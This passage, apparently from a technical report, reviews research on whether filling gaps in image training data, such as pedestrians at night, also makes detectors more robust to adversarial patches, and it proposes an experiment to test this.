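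The method also needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already have found the gap. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that drawing equal numbers of images from each group, or weighting the images so that each group counts equally, performs as well as more complicated methods on the usual benchmarks.

### Whether repairs also weaken attacks

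No published trial appears to have filled a specific gap in driving data and then compared how often newly made attacks succeeded before and after. Gauerhof and colleagues note that their pedestrian detector had not been tested with attacks. The evidence therefore comes from related experiments on general images.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) addressed the question most directly in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained image classifiers to withstand disturbances such as blur, noise and changes of contrast. When the disturbances were well chosen, the classifiers also coped better with natural disturbances absent from their training, but not with deliberate attacks. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Carmon and colleagues likewise found that extra clean images alone gave no protection against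 attacks.

Robustness to attacks does not reliably carry over to natural conditions either. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often brought little or no robustness to natural differences between datasets. Training on larger and more varied data was the main method that helped with natural differences. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) shows that adversarial training can make a model rely more on misleading cues such as the background. Developers who train a model against attacks should therefore retest it on the rare natural conditions.

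Filling a natural gap in the training data should help against attacks that recreate the missing condition. If a detector learns to recognise cars behind flashing emergency lights, an attacker gains less by switching on such lights beside a dark road. Filling the gap could also make some existing adversarial patches less effective. Suppose a detector's confidence threshold is 0.5, and a patch hides a pedestrian by lowering the detector's confidence from 0.6 to 0.4. If better night data raises the unpatched confidence to 0.8, and the patch still lowers it by 0.2, the result is 0.6 and the pedestrian is detected. But an attacker who can study the new detector may find a patch that lowers its confidence by 0.4, which would hide the pedestrian again.

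For a direct test, researchers would train one detector design on three datasets: the original, the original plus 10,000 images of pedestrians at night, and the original plus 10,000 ordinary daytime images. They would then put equal effort into developing new adversarial patches against each version and try the patches by day and at night. If adding the night images made the patches less successful, mainly at night, and adding the daytime images did not, that would be good evidence that the lack of night images had contributed to the vulnerability.
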